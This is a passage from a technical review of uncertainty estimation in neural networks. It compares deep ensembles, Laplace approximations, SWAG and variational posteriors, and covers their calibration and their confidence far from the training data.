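On each of four tasks, they trained an ensemble of $B$ networks on the original data and another $B$ networks on each of $B$ reweighted datasets. The table compares the seed part with the data part and with the ordinary ensemble's estimate. The last column gives the rank correlation between the ensemble's estimate and the seed part.

| Task | $B$ | Data part relative to seed part | Ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation |
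|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions (900 training images) | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture the larger part of the uncertainty. The small-sample bias makes their result look weaker than it is. With only $B$ seeds per dataset, some seed noise remains after averaging and is counted as a data effect, which raises the first ratio by about $1/B$ when disagreement is mild. Correcting for this bias would lower the ImageNet ratio from 0.50 to about 0.25 and the CIFAR-10 ratio from 0.21 to about 0.11.

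The link to Bayesian uncertainty is weaker than these numbers suggest. If the data determined the weights uniquely and training always found them, the seed would make no difference, and the bootstrap estimate would contain only the data part. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think the seed part, which dominates in practice, has the right size. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and unique weights are doubtful assumptions for deep networks. Their experiments do show that an ensemble measures the effect of the seed well but leaves out a smaller effect of the data.

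*Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (Gopal, 2021) argues that ordinary calibration error can't settle the question either. Suppose a model has one unknown mean with a standard Gaussian distribution, and observations have noise of variance 1. The model's prediction for each observation is centred on 0, which gives each a 50% chance of being negative. If the true mean is 0.5, only about 31% will be negative, however many are collected. A mean of 0.5 is quite plausible under the model, but the model still looks miscalibrated because all the observations share the same unknown mean.

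Gopal instead recommends picking one network at random, simulating labels for the whole test set from it, and repeating this to find the range of calibration errors the ensemble predicts. The observed error should fall within that range. The problem is largest when much uncertainty remains, since with more data the posterior would concentrate near 0.5 and the discrepancy would disappear.

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a stricter criterion, epistemic calibration. Among all inputs that receive the same set of member predictions, the true frequency of the class should equal the mean of those predictions. Equivalently, the members' average squared distance from the true frequency should equal their variance. The corresponding error measure groups inputs with similar sets of predictions and compares these two quantities in each group.

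Hoarau tested this on CIFAR-10 images compressed by a separate network, in ten tasks of the form "cat or not a cat". The deep ensemble had ten members. MC dropout and the related DropConnect, which switches off individual weights, were fairly well calibrated by this measure. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were the worst calibrated of the methods designed to produce a spread of predictions.

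But the criterion doesn't test whether the variance has the right size. Hoarau's proof shows that the average squared distance equals the variance plus the squared calibration error of the mean, so the variance cancels from the comparison. Ten copies of one calibrated network would pass perfectly with no disagreement, even if the network was trained on very little data. A good score for MC dropout therefore isn't evidence against Osband's objection. Squaring also makes the errors look small, since a gap of 0.1 between the mean prediction and the true frequency adds only 0.01.

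If the disagreement has the wrong size, one can try to rescale it. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, adjust a trained ensemble with two constants. With $f_k$ for the raw outputs of member $k$ and $\bar f$ for their mean, the new prediction is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_k-\bar f)}{c_1}\right)$$

Softmax turns raw outputs into probabilities. The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature, and $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the differences between members. In a two-class problem, members with log-odds of 1 and 3 give an average probability of 0.84. Setting $c_2 = 2$ moves the log-odds to 0 and 4 and lowers the average to 0.74. If both members have log-odds of 2, the average stays at 0.88 because they have no difference to stretch. A single temperature can't lower confidence where members disagree without also lowering it where they agree.

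Heiss and colleagues choose the constants that minimise NLL on validation data. They tested the method on six text-classification tasks, using both the full training set and a tenth of it, with pre-2025 language models of 17 to 770 million parameters. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, it reduced NLL by up to 15%, and it needed up to 20% fewer classes to include the right answer with high confidence. On most datasets, an ensemble of five members adjusted this way beat one of fifty with ordinary temperature scaling.

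The adjusted epistemic part also fell with more training data, as it should. With fifty members, it was substantially lower for the full training set than for a tenth of it on all six tasks, and with five members on five of the six. The aleatoric part showed no systematic decrease. These results suggest that disagreement between members is informative but its raw size is often wrong, and that correcting the size matters more than adding members. The corrected ensemble still has $K$ sets of predictions, so the $\log K$ limit still applies. The correction also relies on validation data, and it has no effect where all the members agree on a wrong answer, because there are no differences to scale.

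## Confidence far from the training data

Point masses and continuous posteriors provably differ far from the training data. An ensemble's confidence goes to 1 as the input moves away if all its members agree, whereas averaging exactly over a Gaussian posterior keeps confidence below 1.

### Why a single network becomes certain

Most of the theory concerns rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. While the same units are on, each layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant. A finite network has finitely many on–off patterns. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this to divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, with one linear function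 plus a constant in each.

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the line can't re-enter a region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region for good. There the score of class $c$ is

$$f_c(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_c \cdot x + a_c$$

where the slopes $v_c$ and constants $a_c$ no longer change. The class with the largest $v_c \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, and the softmax turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches 1. For example, if there are two classes and the lead equals $\alpha$, the probability is 0.953 at $\alpha = 3$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$. Unless two classes have identical slopes, ties occur for almost no inputs. Temperature scaling doesn't help, since dividing the scores by a constant only delays the approach to 1.

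Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until trained networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Training networks to have low confidence on noise raised the median factor to 45 on CIFAR-10 and to $3 \times 10^{15}$ on digits, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

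Smooth activation functions don't necessarily avoid the problem. A GELU unit, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, flattens out on one side, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides. In radial basis function networks, by contrast, units respond less the further an input is from the training points, and Hein and colleagues prove that the class probabilities become nearly equal far away.

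### An average of K networks

In an ensemble of $K$ ReLU networks, each member eventually gives probability 1 to one class. The average probability of class $c$ therefore tends to the share of members that choose it:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(c \mid \alpha x) = \frac{\text{number of members that choose } c}{K}$$

With five ensemble members and two classes, the confidence can only tend to 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Each member's entropy goes to zero, so any remaining uncertainty counts as epistemic. If all five agree, there is no uncertainty left, however little data they trained on. This is probably what Grefsrud and colleagues saw in their toy problems, where the members gave nearly identical, extremely confident predictions far from the data.

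Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove a related result for inputs with only one extreme feature, such as a patient record with one very unusual measurement. Under mild conditions on the slopes, a ReLU classifier's uncertainty settles at a fixed level, which can be high or low, as that feature grows more extreme. The result also covers ensembles and variational methods that average several sampled networks, and it holds whether uncertainty is measured by entropy, variance or mutual information.

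Whether ensemble members agree far from the training data depends on how training spreads them out. In *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained 50 members on a one-dimensional regression problem. Without hidden layers, the loss had a single minimum and all 50 became the same model. A linear classifier with weight decay also has a single best setting of its weights, so adding members would not lower its confidence far from the training data.

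### A Gaussian over the weights

The exact average over a continuous posterior also tends to a vote share, but a share of probability rather than a count of networks. Take a classifier with one weight, whose log-odds for class 1 are $wx$, and let $w$ have a Gaussian posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. For very large $x$, every network with $w > 0$ chooses class 1 and every network with $w < 0$ chooses class 0. The average therefore tends to

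$$P(w > 0) = \Phi(2) = 0.977$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

Five weights drawn from this Gaussian are all positive with probability $0.977^5$, or about 0.89, in which case their average confidence tends to 1. If one weight is negative, the average tends to 0.8. It takes about 30 draws to have an even chance of including at least one negative weight. To benefit from the continuous posterior, a user has to draw many samples or calculate the average without sampling.

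The usual way to do without samples is the probit approximation, which replaces the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ with a rescaled $\Phi$ so that the integral has a simple formula. If the log-odds have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the predicted probability is approximately

$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

Far from the data, $m$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and $v$ in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so the fraction approaches a constant. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, turned this observation into a theorem. Let the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and keep all the earlier layers fixed. Then for every input,

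$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \text{confidence}(\alpha x) \le \sigma\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, which is the variance in the direction where the weights vary least. If it is positive, the bound is below 1. The theorem applies to binary classification and relies on the probit approximation. A companion theorem for a Gaussian over all the weights also treats the network as linear in its weights near their mean. Neither theorem requires the Gaussian to be close to the true posterior.

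In the one-weight example, the confidence for class 1 changes with distance as follows:

| $x$ | Single network with $w = 1$ | Exact average over the Gaussian | Probit approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.722 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.903 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.970 | 0.954 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.977 | 0.961 |

The theorem's bound for this example is 0.961, but the exact average exceeds it, so the formula bounds the approximated confidence, not the exact one. For the last-layer case, a bound without the probit approximation is easy to derive. If $u$ is the direction in which the last layer's inputs grow, the vote share is $\Phi(\mu \cdot u / \sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u})$, which can't exceed $\Phi(\|\mu\|/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}})$ and so is also below 1.

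The table also shows that the Gaussian average becomes more confident as the input moves away from the training data, although its confidence levels off sooner than a single network's.

### Which kind of spread is needed

A Gaussian over the last layer has only low-dimensional support, yet it keeps the confidence below 1, so full support isn't necessary.

For a two-class ReLU network, full support is enough to keep confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data, provided that predictions are averaged exactly over the approximate posterior. Reversing the signs of the last layer's weights and bias reverses the predicted class, and nearby settings do the same. Full support gives that region of weight space positive probability, so the average always includes networks that predict the other class. The exact posterior has full support under the usual Gaussian prior, so its confidence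 doesn't approach 1 either.

A continuous distribution without full support does not guarantee this. If $w$ were uniformly distributed between 0.9 and 1.1, every network would predict class 1 and the confidence would tend to 1. The spread also has to be in a direction that can change the prediction. Suppose the log-odds are $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with $w_1$ fixed at 1 and a very wide Gaussian over $w_2$. As $x_1$ grows and $x_2$ stays constant, the confidence still tends to 1. Kristiadi and colleagues' bound is informative only if $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive, which excludes such cases.

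Atoms don't always lead to certainty, either. If one of an ensemble's five members disagrees with the rest, the ensemble's confidence approaches 0.8, lower than the Gaussian's 0.977. The exact average of MC dropout also stays below 1 if the last hidden layer has dropout, because one mask removes every unit in that layer and leaves only a constant. But with 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.1, that mask has a probability of $10^{-100}$, so this guarantee is useless in practice.

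*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of directions matters on ordinary problems. It compares Gaussian uncertainty over the last layer with Gaussian uncertainty over all the weights, using linear approximations of the same networks. In theory, for randomly initialised networks, the last-layer version did worse only when there were many more data points than units per layer, and in experiments this disadvantage disappeared after training. Across regression, image and language tasks, the last-layer version consistently matched the full one with much less computation.

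Gillis and Trappenberg are less convinced, because a last-layer method ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers compute the same features for an unfamiliar picture as for a familiar one, no distribution over the last layer's weights can distinguish the two. Both papers cite a 2020 study by Brosse and colleagues but draw different lessons from it. Wilson and colleagues cite it as showing that last-layer methods perform about as well as a full Bayesian network. Gillis and Trappenberg report that last-layer dropout gave only part of the benefit of full dropout or a deep ensemble.

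Another approach chooses the directions by their effect on predictions. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) proposes a Gaussian with variance 1 in the weight directions that, to a first approximation, leave the predictions on the training data unchanged, and variance 0 in the others. Its samples therefore agree on the training data but can disagree elsewhere. This posterior lacks full support by design, yet the thesis reports state-of-the-art calibration and out-of-distribution detection for large models.

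### Mixtures of Laplace approximations

An ensemble can gain the same kind of guarantee if each point mass becomes a Gaussian. In *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) did this with Laplace approximations, which centre a Gaussian on a trained network's weights and set its width from the curvature of the loss. They applied the approximation to each member's last layer. Hoffmann and Elster had already done much the same, but chose the width differently.

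Their theorem covers any number of classes. For member $k$, let the last-layer weights for class $i$ have mean $\mu_i^{(k)}$ and covariance $\Sigma_i^{(k)}$, and define

$$b_i^{(k)} = \frac{\|\mu_i^{(k)}\|}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_i^{(k)})/8}}$$

If the ReLU networks have no biases, then under a multi-class version of the probit approximation, every input far enough from the origin satisfies

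$$\text{confidence} \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\pi_k}{1 + \sum_{i \ne c_k} \exp\left(-b_i^{(k)} - b_{c_k}^{(k)}\right)}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight of member $k$ and $c_k$ is the class it predicts. As the Gaussians narrow to points, the bound rises to 1, which is the value for an ordinary ensemble whose members agree. As they widen without limit, it falls to one divided by the number of classes. In between, it depends heavily on the widths. With ten classes, the bound is 0.86 if every $b$ equals 2, but 0.9996 if every $b$ equals 5.

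Eschenhagen and colleagues compared a plain ensemble with a mixture, each with five members, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. On photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in CIFAR-10, mean confidence fell from 62.8% for the plain ensemble to 52.3% for the mixture. The AUROC for detecting these photographs rose only from 0.954 to 0.962. Confidence on CIFAR-10's own test images also fell, from 96.1% to 93.8%, so some of the reduction was not specific to unfamiliar inputs. Predictions for the whole test set took only slightly longer, at 4.04 seconds instead of 3.80. The house-number photographs have ordinary pixel values, so these results measure how useful the added width is and don't test the far-away theorem.

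### How low the limit is

A limit below 1 can still be very close to 1. In the one-weight example, halving the standard deviation to 0.25 raises the limit to $\Phi(4)$, or 0.99997. More training data generally narrows a posterior, which tends to raise the limit.

Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments gave mixed results. They multiplied noise images by 2,000 and showed them to ten-class networks, for which complete uncertainty would mean a confidence of 10%. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a mean confidence of 98.7%, while a last-layer Laplace approximation had 17.4%. On handwritten digits, the last-layer approximation still had 99.9%, and one of the approximations over all the layers brought this down to 55.6%. So a last-layer approximation can bound confidence below 1 and still not give useful uncertainty.

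They also chose the prior's width partly by rewarding high uncertainty on noise images, so good results on other noise images are not very surprising. The extra width can be a drawback on familiar data. In a test with two easily confused digits, mean confidence on ordinary test images fell from 99.9% to 79.4%.

The follow-up *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces the remaining overconfidence to how fast the variance grows. If the variance grows as $\alpha^2$, the standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. The paper adds a Gaussian process, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features, whose variance is negligible near the data and grows as $\alpha^3$ far away. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, and all the classes become equally likely in the limit.

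For example, adding a variance of $0.01x^3$ to the one-weight classifier's log-odds gives a confidence of about 0.81 at $x = 100$ and 0.54 at $x = 10{,}000$. This variance can be added to a trained network without changing its mean output. But the extra uncertainty comes from an assumption about distant inputs, and a more accurate posterior over the original weights would not have produced it.

It is also unclear how much the far-away limit matters for real inputs. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a noise image multiplied by 2,000 is not a valid image. Hein and colleagues therefore clipped their scaled noise images to the valid range. On ordinary networks, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still had a confidence above 95%, so high confidence on meaningless input also occurs with valid pixel values. However, most real OOD inputs are photographs of the wrong thing or scans from a different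 machine, and the theorems give no bound on the confidence for these inputs.

### Whether exact posteriors are uncertain away from the data

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior, and not only an approximation to it, can be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose there are only two possible functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ everywhere. Once enough data from one region show that $g$ is right, no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, even where there are no data, and this confidence is justified given the prior.

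Real networks can represent far more than two functions, so D'Angelo and Henning also studied infinitely wide networks, which allow exact inference because they are equivalent to Gaussian processes. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) proves that as networks get wider, their exact posteriors converge to the Gaussian process posterior. On a small two-dimensional problem, the uncertainty of an infinitely wide ReLU network didn't follow the location of the data well. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed a similar pattern, so the infinite width was not the cause.

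The most common Gaussian process prior, with a squared exponential kernel, did much better. Its uncertainty starts out the same everywhere and falls only near the training points. ReLU networks lack both features, since their prior uncertainty varies with the input and the correlation between two outputs doesn't depend simply on the distance between the inputs. Networks with cosine units come close to the squared exponential kernel, and in the experiments their uncertainty was high away from the data. Changing only the prior's variance also greatly changed the uncertainty away from the data, although the fit to the data was good with both variances.

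D'Angelo and Henning trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to separate pairs of handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images per pair. They found a picture of clothing with much lower uncertainty than a test digit. Because they picked the extreme cases from each set, this shows that the uncertainty ranges of the two sets overlap, but not that detection usually fails.

They also suggest that uncertainty away from the data can conflict with accurate prediction. If the data follow a repeating pattern, a periodic prior makes better use of them. In their example, the test error was 0.014 with this prior and 0.029 with the squared exponential prior. But the periodic prior also gives confident predictions well outside the observed range, which helps if the pattern continues there but is dangerous otherwise.

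A method's confidence far from the data is therefore a poor measure of how closely it approximates the posterior. If a deep ensemble is confident about an unfamiliar image, it may have left out plausible networks that disagree, or nearly all the networks that are plausible under the chosen architecture and prior may agree. In the second case, covering more of weight space would hardly change the prediction.

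## How full-support approximations are built and where they fail

Adding a little independent Gaussian noise to every weight of a trained network is enough to give an approximate posterior full support. Choosing noise whose width and shape resemble the true posterior is harder. Some methods learn the widths during training. Others calculate them afterwards from the curvature of the loss, or from how much the weights vary late in training.

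### Mean-field variational inference

At each training step, mean-field variational inference (MFVI) draws a network $w = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon$ from its independent Gaussians and uses the gradient of that network's loss to adjust both the means $\mu$ and the widths $\sigma$. With a standard Gaussian prior, the quantity to minimise is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{2} - \log \sigma_i\right) - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right]$$

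The sum comes from the KL divergence to the prior, and it is smallest when every weight has mean 0 and width 1. The last term measures the fit to the data, which usually improves as the widths shrink.

In a large network the prior can easily outweigh the data. A weight of width 0.001 adds 6.4 nats more to the prior's penalty than one of width 1. Farquhar and colleagues had 44,594 retinal images to train on, and a network that gave both classes a probability of 0.5 on every image would have a total loss of only about 31,000 nats. Even a perfect fit would therefore offset the penalty for fewer than 5,000 weights of that precision.

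Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove an extreme version of this for regression. If the activation function is odd, like tanh, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior approach those of the prior as the network gets wider, whatever the data. The exact posterior doesn't do this. For one hidden layer of $M$ units and inputs with $n$ features, they show that

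$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{prior}}[f(x)]\,\right| \le \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1 + \|x\|^2/n}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The KL divergence of the best $q$ has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the network's width, $M$. If the bound were 10 nats and $\|x\|^2/n$ were 1, the data could move the mean prediction by at most 0.094 with 10,000 units and 0.0094 with 1,000,000. In a test with observations at −1 and 1, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's at widths above 1,000.

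The theorem doesn't hold for ReLU networks, although Coker and colleagues give an example of a ReLU network that also underfits. Their general bounds are too loose to be very informative about networks of ordinary width. But the result shows that a posterior can have full support, be the best approximation in its family, and still contain almost no information from the data.

### The soap bubble

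Farquhar and colleagues put MFVI's problems in large networks down to noisy gradients. A Gaussian's density is highest at its mean, but in many dimensions there is far more volume further out. If $D$ weights all have width $\sigma$, the probability density of a sample's distance $r$ from the mean is proportional to

$$r^{D-1}\, e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The first factor grows with distance and the second shrinks. Their product peaks sharply at about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell, which the paper calls a soap bubble.

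A convolutional layer with 3×3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, and the square root of that is 192. At $\sigma = 0.1$, nearly all samples lie between 18.9 and 19.5 from the mean, and two samples are typically about 27 apart. These distances are large because there are so many weights, each of which has moved by only about 0.1.

The standard Gaussian prior also has a bubble, as would the exact posterior if it were a wide Gaussian, so the bubble isn't an error in itself. It can still cause trouble in training, because very different networks give very different gradients. In a layer with 512 channels, Farquhar and colleagues found that the variance of the initial gradients exploded once $\sigma$ passed roughly 0.3. The KL term pulls $\sigma$ towards 1, well above that threshold.

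In a training run on a smaller version of the retinal task, MFVI's accuracy on the training images began to fall after about 150 passes through the data, just as its gradients became much noisier. A network with the radial posterior and the same settings kept improving.

In this run, MFVI's total loss kept falling while the fit got worse, because the prior term improved faster than the data term deteriorated. The worse fit may therefore have resulted from the objective itself, and the run doesn't establish that noise was the cause.

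A second experiment is better evidence for the noise explanation. Farquhar and colleagues discarded samples far from the mean when estimating the data term, which makes the estimate biased but less noisy. This improved training with an initial $\sigma$ of 0.12 and helped most when each step used few samples. Averaging over more samples reduces noise but not bias, so noise was probably at least part of the problem.

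### The radial posterior

The radial posterior changes how far samples land from the mean. For each layer separately, it draws

$$w = \mu + \sigma \odot \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\varepsilon\|}\, r, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Dividing the noise by its length leaves only a random direction, and the single number $r$ sets the distance. The entropy part of the KL divergence is $-\sum_i \log \sigma_i$ plus a constant, as it is for a Gaussian, and the part that involves the prior is estimated by sampling. A pass through the retinal training data took 16.2 minutes, compared with 16.0 for MFVI.

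As long as every $\sigma_i$ is positive, the radial posterior has full support, just like the Gaussian. But the two have very different widths at the same $\sigma$. These are the figures for the 36,864-weight layer at $\sigma = 0.1$, with root-mean-square values for the distances:

| | Mean-field Gaussian | Radial posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of a sample from the mean | 19.2 | 0.1 |
| Distance between two samples | 27 | 0.14 |
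| Deviation of a single weight | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Chance that the whole layer is within 0.01 of the mean | About $10^{-113{,}000}$ | 8% |

Under the radial posterior, a single weight typically deviates 1/192 as much as under the Gaussian. Farquhar points out in the thesis that $\|\varepsilon\|$ is so predictable in a large layer that a formula can replace it. It is close to $\sqrt{D}$, so the radial posterior is nearly a Gaussian of width $\sigma |r|/\sqrt{D}$, with the same $r$ for every weight in the layer.

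The prior still pulls towards wide weights. For the radial posterior, the terms of the KL divergence that depend on $\sigma$ work out as

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{2D} - \log \sigma_i\right)$$

This is smallest at $\sigma_i = \sqrt{D}$, or 192 in the example, where each weight deviates by about 1, as it does under the prior. In the smaller retinal tests, the best radial configuration started from $\sigma = 0.0025$, so training could easily end long before the widths grew that large. The radial posterior may work well partly because it stays narrow for longer.

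Farquhar and colleagues tested how much the radial posterior and MFVI depend on their settings, using 86 random configurations that varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, number of samples per step and initial width. The networks had about 1.3 million parameters and took retinal images shrunk to 256×256 pixels as input. With the radial posterior, 44% of configurations reached a good AUROC for detecting disease and 39% barely beat random guessing. With MFVI, the figures were 11% and 82%.

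The radial posterior was clearly easier to train, but the test doesn't show how much of this came from its shape and how much from its smaller width. The initial values of $\sigma$ ranged from 0.0025 to 0.69, and each gave the radial networks far less noise than the Gaussian ones. A fairer comparison would also have included a Gaussian with its widths and prior scaled down by $\sqrt{D}$. The paper mentions a prior like this, reports no known attempts to use it, and warns that it would not suit sequential learning, where the prior comes from earlier data. On small regression problems with 50 hidden units, the radial posterior and MFVI performed very similarly, as expected if the problem grows with $D$.

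### Laplace approximations and SWAG

A Laplace approximation adds the widths after training, by treating the loss around the trained weights $w^*$ as a quadratic bowl. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, write the resulting posterior as

$$q = \mathcal{N}(w^*, H^{-1})$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, including weight decay. Weights get a small variance in directions where the loss rises steeply and a large one where it is flat. Anyone with a trained network and suitable data can do this, even if someone else trained the network.

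For a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries, so users have to simplify it. A diagonal version ignores all correlations between weights. A Kronecker-factored version handles each layer separately. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it replaces the trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each. Daxberger and colleagues found that the diagonal version did significantly worse.

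"Laplace Redux" reports that when the Laplace approximation is added to a trained network, treating only the last layer's weights as random typically works better than treating all the weights as random, because it underfits less. Its software therefore uses last-layer Laplace by default, even though this gives up full support.

Curvature at one point can also be a poor guide to the width of the posterior. Suppose a network has one weight, a standard Gaussian prior, and a data loss of $1000w^4$. The data loss has zero curvature at its minimum, so the Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of 1, the same as the prior. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.10.

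Networks drawn from a Laplace approximation can accordingly predict badly. The usual remedy is to replace the network with a linear approximation around $w^*$:

$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w^*}(x) + J(x)(w - w^*)$$

Here $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The outputs then have a Gaussian distribution with covariance $J H^{-1} J^\top$, so there is no need to sample networks. Kristiadi and colleagues used the same linearisation to bound confidence far from the data when all the weights are random. But the predictions now come from a linear model, not from the networks in $q$.

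SWAG gets its Gaussian from the training path. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, continue training a finished network at a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving. They record the average weights $\bar w$, each weight's standard deviation $s$, and the last $R$ deviations from the running average, as the columns of a matrix $A$. A new network is then

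$$w = \bar w + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\, s \odot z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(R-1)}}\, A z_2$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard Gaussian noise. The last term captures correlations between weights, but on its own it would confine the samples to an $R$-dimensional plane. The independent noise in the middle term gives SWAG full support, provided that every weight moved.

The width of SWAG's Gaussian depends on the learning rate as well as the data. For a single weight with loss $w^2/2$ and gradient noise of variance 1, the weight's long-run variance is 0.053 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.111 at 0.2, on the same data. Maddox and colleagues found that the assumptions of an earlier theory linking the training path to the posterior fail for deep networks. Their Gaussian still matched the shape of the posterior around the trained network well in the main directions in which the weights moved.

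Many image networks rescale their internal outputs using averages over the training data, and SWAG has to recompute those averages for every network it draws. Daxberger and colleagues found that predicting with 30 SWAG samples took more than ten times as much computation as predicting with a single network. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) describes SWAG's practical applications as still niche.

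### Coverage of a single mode

MFVI, Laplace and SWAG usually describe only one mode of the posterior. Suppose the posterior for one weight has two equal bumps, at −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 0.5. A Gaussian that matches the right-hand bump gives the interval from −4 to −2 a probability of about $10^{-23}$, but the correct value is 0.48. The Gaussian has full support, but in practice samples from it would never land in the left-hand bump.

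Variational training penalizes this only slightly. The KL divergence from the one-bump Gaussian to the posterior is only 0.69 nats, although the Gaussian misses half the posterior's probability. A wide Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the posterior has a divergence of 5.8 nats, because it puts a lot of probability in the empty middle.

Missing a mode harms predictions only if the networks in that mode predict differently from those in the modes the approximation captures. Daxberger and colleagues note that capturing a single mode might be less limiting in practice than it sounds.

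One can cover more modes by training $K$ networks separately and putting a Gaussian around each:

$$q = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

To draw a network from a mixture of Gaussians, the user picks one of the Gaussians at random and samples from it. Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG builds the mixture from SWAG approximations, and Eschenhagen and colleagues build theirs from Laplace approximations over the last layer. A single full-support Gaussian already gives some probability to every region of weight space, so the gain from a mixture comes entirely from moving probability to better regions.

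*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) compared such a mixture of five Gaussians with an ordinary five-member ensemble on CIFAR-10. The mixture had better accuracy (94.4% against 93.6%) and NLL (0.179 against 0.198), but its ECE was about twice as high (0.029 against 0.014). The individual networks were trained differently in the two approaches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussians' width.

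### The dispute over independent weights

MFVI also assumes that the weights are independent. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that this restricts the predictions of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Let $p$ and $q$ be inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and let $r$ be a point between them that is closer to the origin than either. For any independent Gaussians over the weights,

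$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both ends of a line between two inputs, it can't exceed 0.14 in the middle, even if the middle is a wide gap in the data. MC dropout has a similar limitation. When it doesn't drop inputs, its variance is a convex function of the input, so the variance can't be higher in the middle of a line than at both ends. The first method has full support and MC dropout has discrete support, so support doesn't explain why they share this failure.

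The proof starts from the output layer. If the first layer is fixed, the output's variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ is its output weight and $b$ is the output bias. Every term is convex in $x$, so the sum can't have a peak between two low points. Correlated weights would add negative terms, which could make such a peak possible.

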